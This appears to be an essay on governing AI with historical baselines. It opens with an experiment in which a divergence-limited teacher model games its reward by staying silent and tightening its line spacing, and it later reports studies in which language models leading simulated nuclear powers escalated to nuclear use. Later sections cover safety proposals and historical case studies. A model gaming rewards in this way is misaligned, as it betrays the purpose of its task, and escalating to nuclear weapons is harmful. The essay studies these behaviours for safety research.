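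The teacher with 20 nats learned to earn reward by saying nothing, though kind and helpful teaching would also have earned it. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. The teacher used many of its nats early on to establish the silence. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so the teacher needed few nats to continue it. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. The teacher with 10 nats didn't have enough to change the spacing and established the silence less reliably.

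The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. It judged the untuned Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7 per cent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7 per cent.

A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitator expects about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly give empty replies to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the imitator, which is the gap that the theory describes. Although the same budget had to cover more text in longer conversations, empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

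The experiment left much of the theory untested. Staying silent was a simple policy, but the researchers did not show that high-scoring policies are simple in general. They didn't wait for an unprecedented event or vary how unfamiliar the conversation was, and they say that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to demonstrate the theorem itself. The harm they found was rudeness by the teacher, as judged by a machine. They did show that a limit on divergence can permit a large and lasting change in conduct if the new conduct is simple.

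### Keeping only what plausible models agree on

Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen had developed earlier with other colleagues. It keeps the hypotheses that remain plausible given the record. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability.

Imagine a run on the banks driven by AI traders, with three hypotheses about what trusted officials would do. The numbers here are invented.

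| Response | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the markets for a day | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Guarantee all deposits | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Seize all private computers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.3 |

An ordinary imitator would average the three hypotheses and so give seizing computers some probability, which an optimiser could amplify. A pessimistic imitator would give it none if even one plausible hypothesis ruled it out.

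The guarantee holds only if the true description of the officials is among the hypotheses at the start. If the threshold for staying in the set is low enough, the true description stays in it permanently with high probability. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives it, so while the set includes the true description, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the officials would. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore within the same divergence of the officials, and anything the officials would never do has probability zero.

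That protection covers only actions the imitated people would never take. Past governments have expelled whole populations, so a pessimistic imitator of governments in general may well keep expulsion among its possible actions. Someone therefore has to choose which officials to trust as examples for the AI to imitate.

The AI may also keep asking for help for a long time. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that the cubes of the probability of asking at each decision have a finite sum, so the probability must fall towards zero, though possibly slowly. If it fell as t to the power of −0.4, which the proof allows, the AI would still ask about one time in forty at its ten-thousandth decision. It is also not known how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on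 one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers every relevant possibility.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related but more practical method. It combines several models, some of which may be unsafe, and requires only sampling outputs from each model and looking up the probability each gives to any output. In every round, the method draws an output from a randomly chosen model. With three models of which at least two are safe, it accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. An output with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.01 is accepted about 62 per cent of the time, while one with 0.3, 0.001 and 0.001 is accepted about 1 per cent of the time. If the method accepts no output within R rounds, it abstains. Its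 risk is at most R times the average risk of the two safest models, even if nobody knows which two those are.

If all the models are unsafe on some question, the method gives no protection. Even harmless language models may agree so little on exact wording that the method abstains too often, though this should be less of a problem when they choose from a short list of policies. Shared ignorance is harder to avoid, because imitators trained on the same archives have the same gaps. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), a study of groups of language models answering medical questions, found that unanimous answers can rest on a common misconception. Counter-evidence changed 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of correct ones. Challenging a consensus therefore gives some information about whether to trust it, although most of the wrong answers did not change.

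### When the people asked have no precedent either

One objection is that the officials the AI asks for help have never seen the situation either. A minister who has to decide whether copied minds may vote has no more cases to draw on than the AI does.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study an agent that starts with no knowledge of a world in which some mistakes are permanent. It can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. The agent asks when its situation is very different from every relevant situation it has already asked about, and otherwise follows an ordinary learning method. They prove that over a long enough period the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often. But the mentor may be mediocre, and an agent that matched a mentor who would lead the country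 into disaster would still satisfy the theorem.

Asking the mentor is still useful because it stops an optimiser from treating a leftover probability as permission. It also leaves the decision to people who can delay, commission research, try a measure in one town or admit that they don't know. The proof doesn't cover these advantages, and they all take time. The agent also applies the mentor's answers to similar situations later, so a hasty first ruling on digital voters could settle many other cases before anyone had seen its effects. Another proposal is to consult a prediction of what people would conclude after long deliberation, but this raises its own dispute about comparable cases.

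The proof assumes local generalization, meaning that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the agent needs a description that treats the two spots as different. This requirement is a serious problem where familiar actions have new effects. The agent could mistake the retirement campaign run by a persuasive AI for a familiar case and not ask for help.

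The number of requests could also be unmanageable. In the part of the proof about avoiding catastrophe, the limit on requests over T decisions grows as T to the power of (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Leaving aside constant factors, the limit for a million decisions would be about 32,000 requests if n were 1 and more than 530,000 if n were 10, and describing a society takes far more than ten numbers.

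Experiments on detecting unfamiliar conditions give mixed results. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, by Plaut, reports tests in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the AI collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the AI hand over to an expert when something seemed unfamiliar. Several established detection methods did no better than handing over at random. Under one of the two best methods, the AI asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, which amounts to asking when a level is taking too long. Plaut points out that this worked only because running to the wall does no harm. He attributes the failures to the fact that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those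 the detectors usually have to find. A governing AI may face even subtler changes, such as a tax that has the same name and rate as before but different effects.

Language models can use an option to quit a task. Plaut and his collaborators gave 12 models 144 tasks involving software tools and told them when they should quit. The average safety score rose by 0.40 on a three-point scale, and the helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. The tests didn't show whether quitting made the difference or whether any safety reminder would have worked as well.

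Abstaining is safe only if the task can be left undone. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent with no mentor that each time either follows its trained policy or abstains. The reward for abstaining is always zero. The reward for acting is at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit and grows as conditions become less familiar. If the agent acts the first time without considering how unfamiliar the situation is, its expected loss can be infinite. A cautious agent can do well if enough situations are close to what it knows.

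When every situation is far from any precedent, caution no longer helps the agent learn. Acting might be good everywhere or disastrous everywhere, and the agent can find out only by acting. If acting is disastrous, trying it once loses about as much as never acting would lose if acting were good, so no method can guarantee a good long-run average.

Liaw and Plaut conclude that an agent in this position should always abstain. A government doesn't have that option, because doing nothing during a pandemic or a bank run is also a policy, and it may do considerable harm. Abstaining can also mean switching to a fallback policy known to be safe. For a governing AI, typical past policy was supposed to be that fallback.

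### Language models as national leaders

Today's language models partly imitate people, since they first learn from a vast amount of human writing. Researchers have put them in charge of imaginary states. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides privately chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

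At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule that simulated accidents escalated its choice. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

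No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so if the models had reproduced what leaders did, nuclear use should have been very rare. Payne suggests, among other explanations, that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that they may have absorbed Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The second possibility matters for any historical baseline learned from text, because strategists wrote a great deal about actions that governments never took, and a model trained on the written record learns from those arguments as well as from governments' decisions.

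The human record may also make leaders look safer than they were. Payne notes that we can observe only crises that ended without nuclear use, and there are few of them. Even after 20 such crises, the true rate of nuclear use could be as high as about one in seven per crisis, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That is still far below the 95 per cent rate in the game, but the game's rules explain part of the difference. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game, whereas real leaders deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon have more than territory to consider.

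Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much less nuclear use with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the wording and the state the model was advising, and gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

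Part of the gap between the two studies arises because one measures nuclear use per game and the other per decision. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, so each gave about 31 opportunities to use a nuclear weapon. At 1.9 per cent per decision, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, about 45 per cent of such games would include nuclear use if the decisions were independent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the pressure of an ongoing contest and from differences between the models. A governing AI would make decisions for decades, so even a rate that looks reassuring on a single question could be far too high.

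The models also behaved differently under different conditions. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, GPT-5.2 would have seemed restrained if it had been tested only in games without a deadline.

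Jensen and colleagues found that models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The variation between answers to the same question is harder to defend. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The language of the question can also affect the result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often after reasoning in Japanese than in English. A base distribution needs one probability for each action, but these models would give different probabilities depending on how an official phrased the request.

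Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the scenarios they gave to language models. An earlier study compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another study, in which all five models tested were prone to sudden escalation. This suggests that Payne's result isn't limited to the three models he tested.

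In simulations of this kind, unlike in history, researchers can repeat a crisis with one detail changed. This can show that a model's restraint depends on a deadline, which a few real crises could never establish. But the simulations don't show how often real governments would escalate. A cabinet has generals who may refuse an order, allies to consult and the option of asking for more information, and the benchmark's fixed answers left out most of these. The models were also trained further after they learned to predict text, so their choices are not pure imitation. The results are better evidence about what happens when a language model is in charge than about what presidents would do.

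### Models trained only on old texts

Modern text describes how the twentieth century turned out, so nobody can use models trained on it to test how well an old record applies to later conditions. Some researchers have therefore trained models on only old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on books, parliamentary debates, court proceedings and other English texts written between 1700 and 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, Talkie, trained on text from before 1931.

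Luo and colleagues measured such models' surprise at historical events, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to an event's description. Across 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, the models trained on old text showed more surprise at events after their cut-off dates, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. Talkie's developers report a similar rise after 1930, in a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*. The rise was especially marked for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

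A governing AI could use surprise as a warning that it faces conditions its record doesn't cover. The levelling-off suggests that the warning might not distinguish a world that has changed somewhat from one that has changed completely. It may also fail to occur when a familiar policy has new effects.

Models trained on old text could support a closer test of historical policy than any described so far. Researchers could describe the Great Depression, or a city with a new antibiotic, to a model trained on text up to 1913, ask it to rank possible policies, and compare its ranking with what happened when governments tried them. This would show how well a baseline from one period works in the next, at least for changes as large as those of the twentieth century. The tests by Luo and colleagues measure whether a model predicts an event, which is weak evidence of whether it would govern well afterwards.

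There are two obstacles. The first is that later knowledge leaks into the training data through library stamps, editors' notes and wrongly dated pages. Luo and colleagues point out that Talkie can name the US president of 1936. The second is that the models are weak. TypewriterLM answered 43.3 per cent of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions correctly, while a smaller modern model answered 77.4 per cent correctly. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text were best at giving high probabilities to authentic answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing freely, and no model was fully persuasive. If a model trained on text up to 1913 gave poor advice about the Depression, it would be hard to tell whether the ideas of 1913 or the model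 itself was to blame.

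## Case histories of old rules under new conditions

Models trained on old texts may one day simulate how one period's policies would work in the next. History already contains real cases of governments keeping a rule after the conditions behind it had changed. A case is most informative when we can tell what condition the rule relied on, how people noticed that the condition no longer held, and how long they took to correct the rule.

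### English poor relief

Under laws of 1598 and 1601, each English parish looked after its own poor. Local overseers taxed the occupiers of property, supported the old and the sick, apprenticed poor children, and were supposed to find work for able-bodied people who had none. From 1662 a parish could send poor newcomers back to the parish where they belonged. The system worked best when most people stayed near home, the overseers knew the claimants, and a full-time farm wage normally bought enough bread, though none of these conditions was written into the law.

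These conditions weakened as the population grew, spinning machines took over work that farm labourers' families had done at home, and people moved to industrial towns. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites estimates that the share of British men working in agriculture fell from 61.2 per cent in 1700 to 28.6 per cent in 1840.

In 1795 a poor harvest and the war with France drove up the price of bread. Berkshire magistrates met at an inn in Speenhamland to discuss fixing farm wages, which an old statute allowed, but decided to top up incomes from the parish tax instead. When a gallon loaf cost a shilling (12 pence), a working man was to have 3 shillings a week for himself and 1 shilling and 6 pence for each other family member. For every penny the loaf rose above a shilling, he would get 3 pence more for himself and a penny more for each of the others.

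A man with a wife and three children was therefore due 9 shillings a week when the loaf cost a shilling, and 11 shillings and 4 pence when it cost 4 pence more. If he earned 8 shillings, the parish paid the difference. If his employer then cut his pay to 6 shillings, the parish paid 2 shillings more and the family was no worse off. So the scale was safe only if employers didn't use it to cut wages and labourers kept working when extra earnings gained them nothing.

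Critics said both things went wrong. Poor relief in England and Wales cost about £2 million a year in the mid-1780s and nearly £8 million in 1818, although prices and population had risen too. Farm labourers across the south rioted in 1830. A royal commission reported in 1834 that allowances lowered wages and encouraged idleness and large families, and Parliament changed the law that year, 39 years after the Speenhamland meeting. The new law grouped parishes into unions under a central commission, which aimed to help able-bodied people only inside workhouses, where life would be worse than the poorest independent labourer's.

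Historians now dispute much of this account. Mark Blaug argued in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963) that relief was high where wages were already low and winter unemployment was common, so the commissioners had mistaken the effect for the cause. He then examined the answers to the commission's own questionnaire and found that few parishes were still topping up wages by 1832. George Boyer, in *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* (1990), attributed the payments to the interests of grain farmers, who dominated parish government and needed labourers to stay through the winter until the next harvest. The parish tax let them share the cost with neighbours who hired nobody. Boyer did agree with the commissioners that child allowances raised birth rates. Gregory Clark and Marianne Page, in *Welfare Reform, 1834* (2019), compared parishes that had spent a lot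 on relief with parishes that had spent little. If the old system had been doing damage, the high-spending parishes should have gained most when the new law cut payments, but Clark and Page found no sign of the alleged harm.

If the revisionists are mostly right, the old rule was a response to rural unemployment that it had not caused, and much of the harm came from the reform that replaced it. This is a problem for a historical baseline, because the record includes people's verdicts on policies as well as the policies themselves, and a verdict can be wrong for a very long time. A list of failed policies compiled in 1900 would have included wage supplements. As late as 1969, an adviser to President Nixon used the old account of Speenhamland to argue against a guaranteed income for families.

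### The Colorado River Compact

The measurements are much better for the Colorado River. In 1922 negotiators from seven western US states divided its water between an Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and a Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). Each basin got 7.5 million acre-feet a year. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), the division relied on an estimated average flow of about 18 million acre-feet a year between 1906 and 1921. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year.

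| Quantity | Million acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Estimated flow, 1906–1921 | about 18 |
| Promised to the seven states and Mexico | 16.5 |
| Average flow, 1906–2017 | 14.8 |
| Average flow, 2000–2024 | 12.9 |
| Average use, including evaporation, 2020–2024 | 13.1 |

The negotiators had drawn their estimate from unusually wet years. The average flow for 1906 to 2017, reported in the University of Arizona's *Colorado River Basin-Wide Negotiations for the New 2026 Operational Guidelines* (2025), is 1.7 million acre-feet below what the states and Mexico were promised. The climate has also changed since then. KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) describes the drought since 2000 as the region's worst dry spell in at least 1,200 years and attributes it largely to global warming. A historical baseline could likewise come from unusually favourable years, and conditions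 could then get worse.

For decades the shortfall did little harm. The seven states had about six million people in 1922, according to Colorado Politics' *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management* (2026), whereas 40 million people now depend on the river. The Upper Basin never used its full share, and even in 2020–2024 it took only 3.8 million acre-feet of its 7.5 million. Two reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, supplied water in dry years. The rule looked safe because the system had spare water, so its record over that period is little evidence of how it would perform once the spare water was gone.

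Better evidence was available long before the crisis. In 1976 Charles Stockton and Gordon Jacoby used tree rings to estimate the river's flow over several centuries, and put the average at about 13.5 million acre-feet. Eric Kuhn and John Fleck argue in *Science Be Dammed* (2019) that decision-makers in the 1920s disregarded studies pointing to lower flows. But the rule stayed the same despite this evidence, because any change would take water from someone with a legal claim to it.

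In 2007 the states agreed on rules for sharing shortages, but these expire at the end of 2026. The 2007 agreements took less than three years to negotiate, and the current talks have already taken longer (CalMatters, 2026). The states missed a federal deadline in February 2026. By the summer, the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since May 1957, before Lake Powell existed. In June, the acting head of the Bureau of Reclamation said his department had offered three solutions it thought the states could accept, and had been wrong each time. He said the states could not agree even on a two-year deal (Colorado Politics, *With no 7-state deal*, 2026).

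On 21 August 2026 the federal government imposed its own ten-year framework for the Colorado River, under which officials will write new operating guidelines about every two years. The National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) reports cuts for 2027 and 2028 of 27.1 per cent for Arizona, 16.7 per cent for Nevada and 10 per cent for California. The Upper Basin has only voluntary targets. Nevada sued on 24 August.

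Part of the legal dispute is over whether the Upper Basin states must make up a shortfall caused by drought. The compact's original division of the water is still in force after 104 years, and it says that these states will not *cause* the flow downstream to fall below 75 million acre-feet in any ten years. The drafters didn't settle whether that covers drought, because in 1922 there seemed to be water to spare. Arizona says that the water is owed, while the Upper Basin replies that its own use isn't what has shrunk the river.

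### Treaties and land sales with colonial powers

Thirty Native American tribes depend on the Colorado River, and none took part in the 1922 negotiations. In earlier periods, colonial powers had often dealt with indigenous peoples through treaties and land purchases. Both sides had long experience of diplomacy, and this approach could work tolerably well for a time. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes the Great Lakes region between 1650 and 1815, where Europeans and Algonquian peoples had to find terms both could accept because neither could force the other. The arrangement collapsed once the United States no longer needed Native allies or trade.

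Under the old rule, an agreement transferred what both sides said it transferred. The rule relied on the two sides having roughly equal power and understanding the words in the same way. In 1737 the Penn family, who owned the colony of Pennsylvania, produced what they said was an old deed granting them Lenape land as far as a man could walk in a day and a half. The Lenape expected an ordinary walk, with rests. The Penns' agents had a path cleared and hired three fast walkers, one of whom covered more than sixty miles. The surveyors then drew the boundary line at an angle that took in still more land. The custom had been safe between people who measured in the same way, but the Penns used it to take the Lenape's homeland. The Lenape protested within a few years. In 2006 a US appeals court rejected their descendants' claim, holding that even a fraudulent purchase had ended their title.

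In New Zealand, relative power changed after the agreement. When Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, there were perhaps 80,000 Māori in the country and about 2,000 Europeans, but by 1858 Europeans were in the majority. The Māori text promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands, while the English text gave sovereignty to the Crown. The treaty also gave the Crown the first right to buy any land Māori wanted to sell. Officials presented this as protection against speculators, but it also meant the Crown had no rival bidders.

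In 1848 the Crown's agent bought about 13.5 million acres of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu people for £2,000 and promised to set land aside for them. Officials reserved about 6,400 acres. Ngāi Tahu began protesting almost at once, but New Zealand did not create a tribunal for such grievances until 1975, and did not let it hear claims going back to 1840 until 1985. In 1998, 150 years after the sale, the government apologised and paid compensation worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what Ngāi Tahu had lost.

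These cases are relevant to a governing AI that keeps to ordinary rules on contracts and treaties while other parties become much more capable. Such an AI might enforce a sale of land or voting rights, with plenty of precedent for each step, even if the buyer's AI understood the terms far better than the seller did.

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, uses colonial history in his essay to explore a worst case in which AI first concentrates economic and political power, and the people who hold that power then stop needing workers. AI remains under human control throughout, but its owners have no material reason to keep up public education, pensions or democracy. He presents this as a tail risk and thinks good policy could avoid it.

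In one part of the scenario, people lose abilities. Suppose an AI system improves from outperforming half of human programmers to outperforming 85 per cent. Many students who hear about this may decide not to learn programming. The same system, with no further improvement, might then outperform 95 per cent of the next generation. Firms adopt more AI, fewer people learn the skill, and children grow up with fewer working adults to copy. Carvalho suggests that the closest precedent may be what happened to indigenous societies when colonial governments took their land and children and suppressed their rituals, hunting and political institutions. Many communities could then neither maintain their old way of life nor find a place in the new economy.

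The precedent shows that a whole society can lose skills quickly. But colonial governments destroyed those institutions by force, often among people already devastated by epidemics, whereas Carvalho's students choose not to study. One can reasonably doubt that the two processes are the same kind of case, and Carvalho does not estimate how likely his scenario is.

His essay also gives a simpler example of a familiar rule whose effects change. A family that owns a car factory today sells cars and spends the profits on food, clothes and staff, and the state taxes the company's profits, the wages and the purchases. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and did its housework, there would be no transactions to tax, and the revenue would disappear even if the tax code stayed the same.

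### Courts that restore an earlier balance

Some legal systems can adapt an old rule without new legislation. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1791, forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", and in most cases police need a warrant from a judge to conduct a search. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) argues that the Supreme Court changes what counts as a search to keep the overall balance of power steady. In his account, the Court tightens the rules when a new technology gives the police much more power and loosens them when it helps criminals escape the police. Kerr restated the theory in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment*, a reply to a critic.

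The US Supreme Court has ruled both for and against the police when applying the Fourth Amendment to new technology. In 1925 it let police search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to suspect it carried contraband, because the driver could leave before a judge issued one. In 1928 it held that tapping a telephone line outside a house was not a search because nobody had entered the property. It reversed this approach in 1967. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police had pointed a heat sensor at a house to look for lamps used to grow cannabis. The Court called this a search and said it aimed to preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the amendment was adopted.

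Location data raised the problem on a larger scale. Before mobile phones, following someone for weeks took a team of officers, so the police rarely did it and the law barely needed to limit it. The effort required protected people's privacy, much as it had limited grant applications at the NIH. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of a suspect's phone location records.

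The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to shorter periods and more precise data. After a bank robbery in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a warrant requiring Google to search for every phone within 150 metres of the bank around the time of the crime. Google's Location History service, which more than 500 million people had switched on, recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The search first returned 19 unnamed users. Police narrowed these to nine and then to three, whom Google identified, including Okello Chatrie. On 29 June 2026 the Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in such data, even when it covers a short period and is stored by a company.

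Following Kerr's theory, a governing AI could try to preserve the balance that an old policy maintained, and change the policy when technology upset that balance. For the retirement campaign that a persuasive AI might run, this would mean estimating how much posters and television influenced people and limiting the new campaign to a similar level of influence. This accounts for changes in a policy's effects better than copying the old campaign would.

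However, the earlier balance is hard to pin down exactly. The appeals court in Chatrie's case split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. *Kyllo* also applied only to devices that the general public doesn't commonly use, so the protection it gives may shrink as heat sensors get cheaper. And if the old balance was unjust, a faithful adjustment preserves the injustice.

The correction was also slow. Google received its first warrant of this kind in 2016, and the ruling came a decade later. Google received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. By the time of the ruling, it had moved the data onto users' own phones, and since July 2025 it has been unable to answer such requests. The Supreme Court also left the lower court to decide whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid. *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data* (Fritze,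 2026) calls the decision relatively limited and quotes Justice Alito's complaint in dissent that nothing in the majority opinion would affect the outcome for Chatrie.

Kerr considers delay an important precondition for successful adjustment. A court that rules too early has to guess how people will use a technology, and may lock in the wrong rule. Waiting makes sense when a tool spreads over a decade and the harm from its misuse can be undone, but much less sense when a new capability could do permanent harm within months.

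### When circumstances change in international law

International law makes it much harder to abandon an old rule. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, covers a "fundamental change of circumstances". A state can use it to leave a treaty only if:

- the change is fundamental, and the parties did not foresee it
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent
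- the change radically transforms the obligations that remain

A state cannot use the article to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, or to escape any treaty if the change resulted from the state's own breach of an international obligation.

The leading case concerns a system of dams on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia, both then communist, signed a treaty to build the dams together at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in 1989 after protests about the environmental effects, and in 1992 it announced that it was terminating the treaty. It argued that the communist system had ended, the project no longer made economic sense, and environmental knowledge and law had advanced. Czechoslovakia went ahead alone and diverted much of the Danube.

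The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument in 1997. It held that the political conditions of 1977 were not closely enough linked to the treaty's purpose, which was to produce power, control floods and improve navigation. The court accepted that the project might have become less profitable, but not enough to radically change the parties' obligations. It also held that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and that the treaty had clauses that let the parties take it into account. The court found that both sides had broken the treaty, that it remained in force, and that they had to negotiate. Hungary never built the dam at Nagymaros. Slovakia, which had inherited the dispute, went back to the court in 1998 with a request that it did not formally drop until 2017.

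The argument that changed circumstances release a state from a treaty occasionally succeeds. In 1998 the European Court of Justice accepted that the war and the break-up of Yugoslavia justified suspending a trade agreement. But few changes will be enough, since even the collapse of communism in Hungary and Czechoslovakia didn't release them from their Danube treaty.

Such strictness is justified because circumstances are always changing in some respect, so a party that may judge for itself when they have changed enough can escape any promise it dislikes. Likewise, a governing AI that could drop its historical baseline whenever it judged the world to be new would hardly be bound by it. The drawback is that people may remain bound by a rule after the reasons for it have gone. The requirement that the change be unforeseen would also cause trouble. Governments already discuss superintelligence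 openly, so a state that signed a treaty in 2026 might find it hard to argue later that nobody had foreseen what AI would do.

A more practical approach may be for the people who make a rule to also agree on how to revise it, as the Danube partners did with clauses that let them respond to new knowledge. The two-year guidelines for the Colorado River work this way, although the state of Colorado's negotiator has said that constant renegotiation would be incredibly difficult.

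### How much chosen cases can prove

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. Historians rarely study rules that kept working under new conditions or were quickly repaired. For example, in the 1890s Germany's highest court held that electricity was not a "thing", so taking it was not theft. Parliament created a separate offence in 1900, and few people outside German law schools have heard of the problem. Without a count of such repairs, the cases can show how old rules fail but not how often. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) uses Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany as examples of rapid economic change in countries with weak institutions. Liu acknowledges the limits of these examples, describing them as illustrative, not predictive.

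Hindsight also makes the hidden conditions look more obvious than they were. The Colorado compact depended on the flow of the river, but also on the states continuing to exist, farmers wanting water and dams holding. We single out the flow because that condition failed. A governing AI would have to pick out the condition that was about to fail from thousands that were not, and a list of past failures would help only modestly.

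The people who corrected these rules still had power, and they tended to use it for their own benefit. Farm labourers had no vote in 1834, and the reform mainly suited those who paid the parish tax. Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908, when most working men could vote. Carvalho argues that western elites built the welfare state because they feared revolution and needed healthy, educated workers. The states on the Colorado have senators and lawyers, while the Lenape had neither and got nothing back. The successful corrections therefore don't show that societies fix bad rules simply because they notice them. If a governing AI had taken over the courts, the police and the treasury, a society might lose the means it used to correct bad rules in the past, even if every policy stayed within the historical range.

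The changes in these cases were also slow compared with those that some researchers expect from AI. In Liu's German example, one of the faster cases, the number of people out of work went from nearly 1.3 million to over 6 million in less than three years, between the summer of 1929 and the start of 1932, and the slow response of institutions was one of several causes of the political collapse that followed. English poor relief and the law on wiretaps each took 39 years to correct. At the pace of the past century, output per person roughly doubles in that time. If output doubled every year, as in Hanson's projection, the same delay would cover 39 doublings. AI might shorten the delay by doing research and drafting laws much faster, but a lack of information was not always the obstacle. The Colorado River states, for example, have had a good estimate of the river's long-run flow since 1976.

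## Studies of states that depend less on their citizens

When British working men won old-age pensions, they had power both because they could vote and because the government needed them to dig coal, pay taxes and fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and economies have served people largely because they needed them, and that AI could end that need. If so, a historical baseline is weaker than it looks, because every policy in it comes from a government that depended on its people.

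### What rulers have needed

On this account, people influence large institutions both deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and as a side effect of being needed. A state funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whoever is in power, and a company whose customers are workers has a reason to make what they want.

The need for soldiers and police restrains rulers too. A government that badly mistreats the families its soldiers come from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others take over. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. In October 1989, a month before the Berlin Wall opened, around 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig, and the armed units there didn't fire.

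Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute much of the growth of schooling and political rights to states' need for skilled workers and motivated armies. They extend this explanation to autocracies, arguing that autocratic governments' investment in public education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

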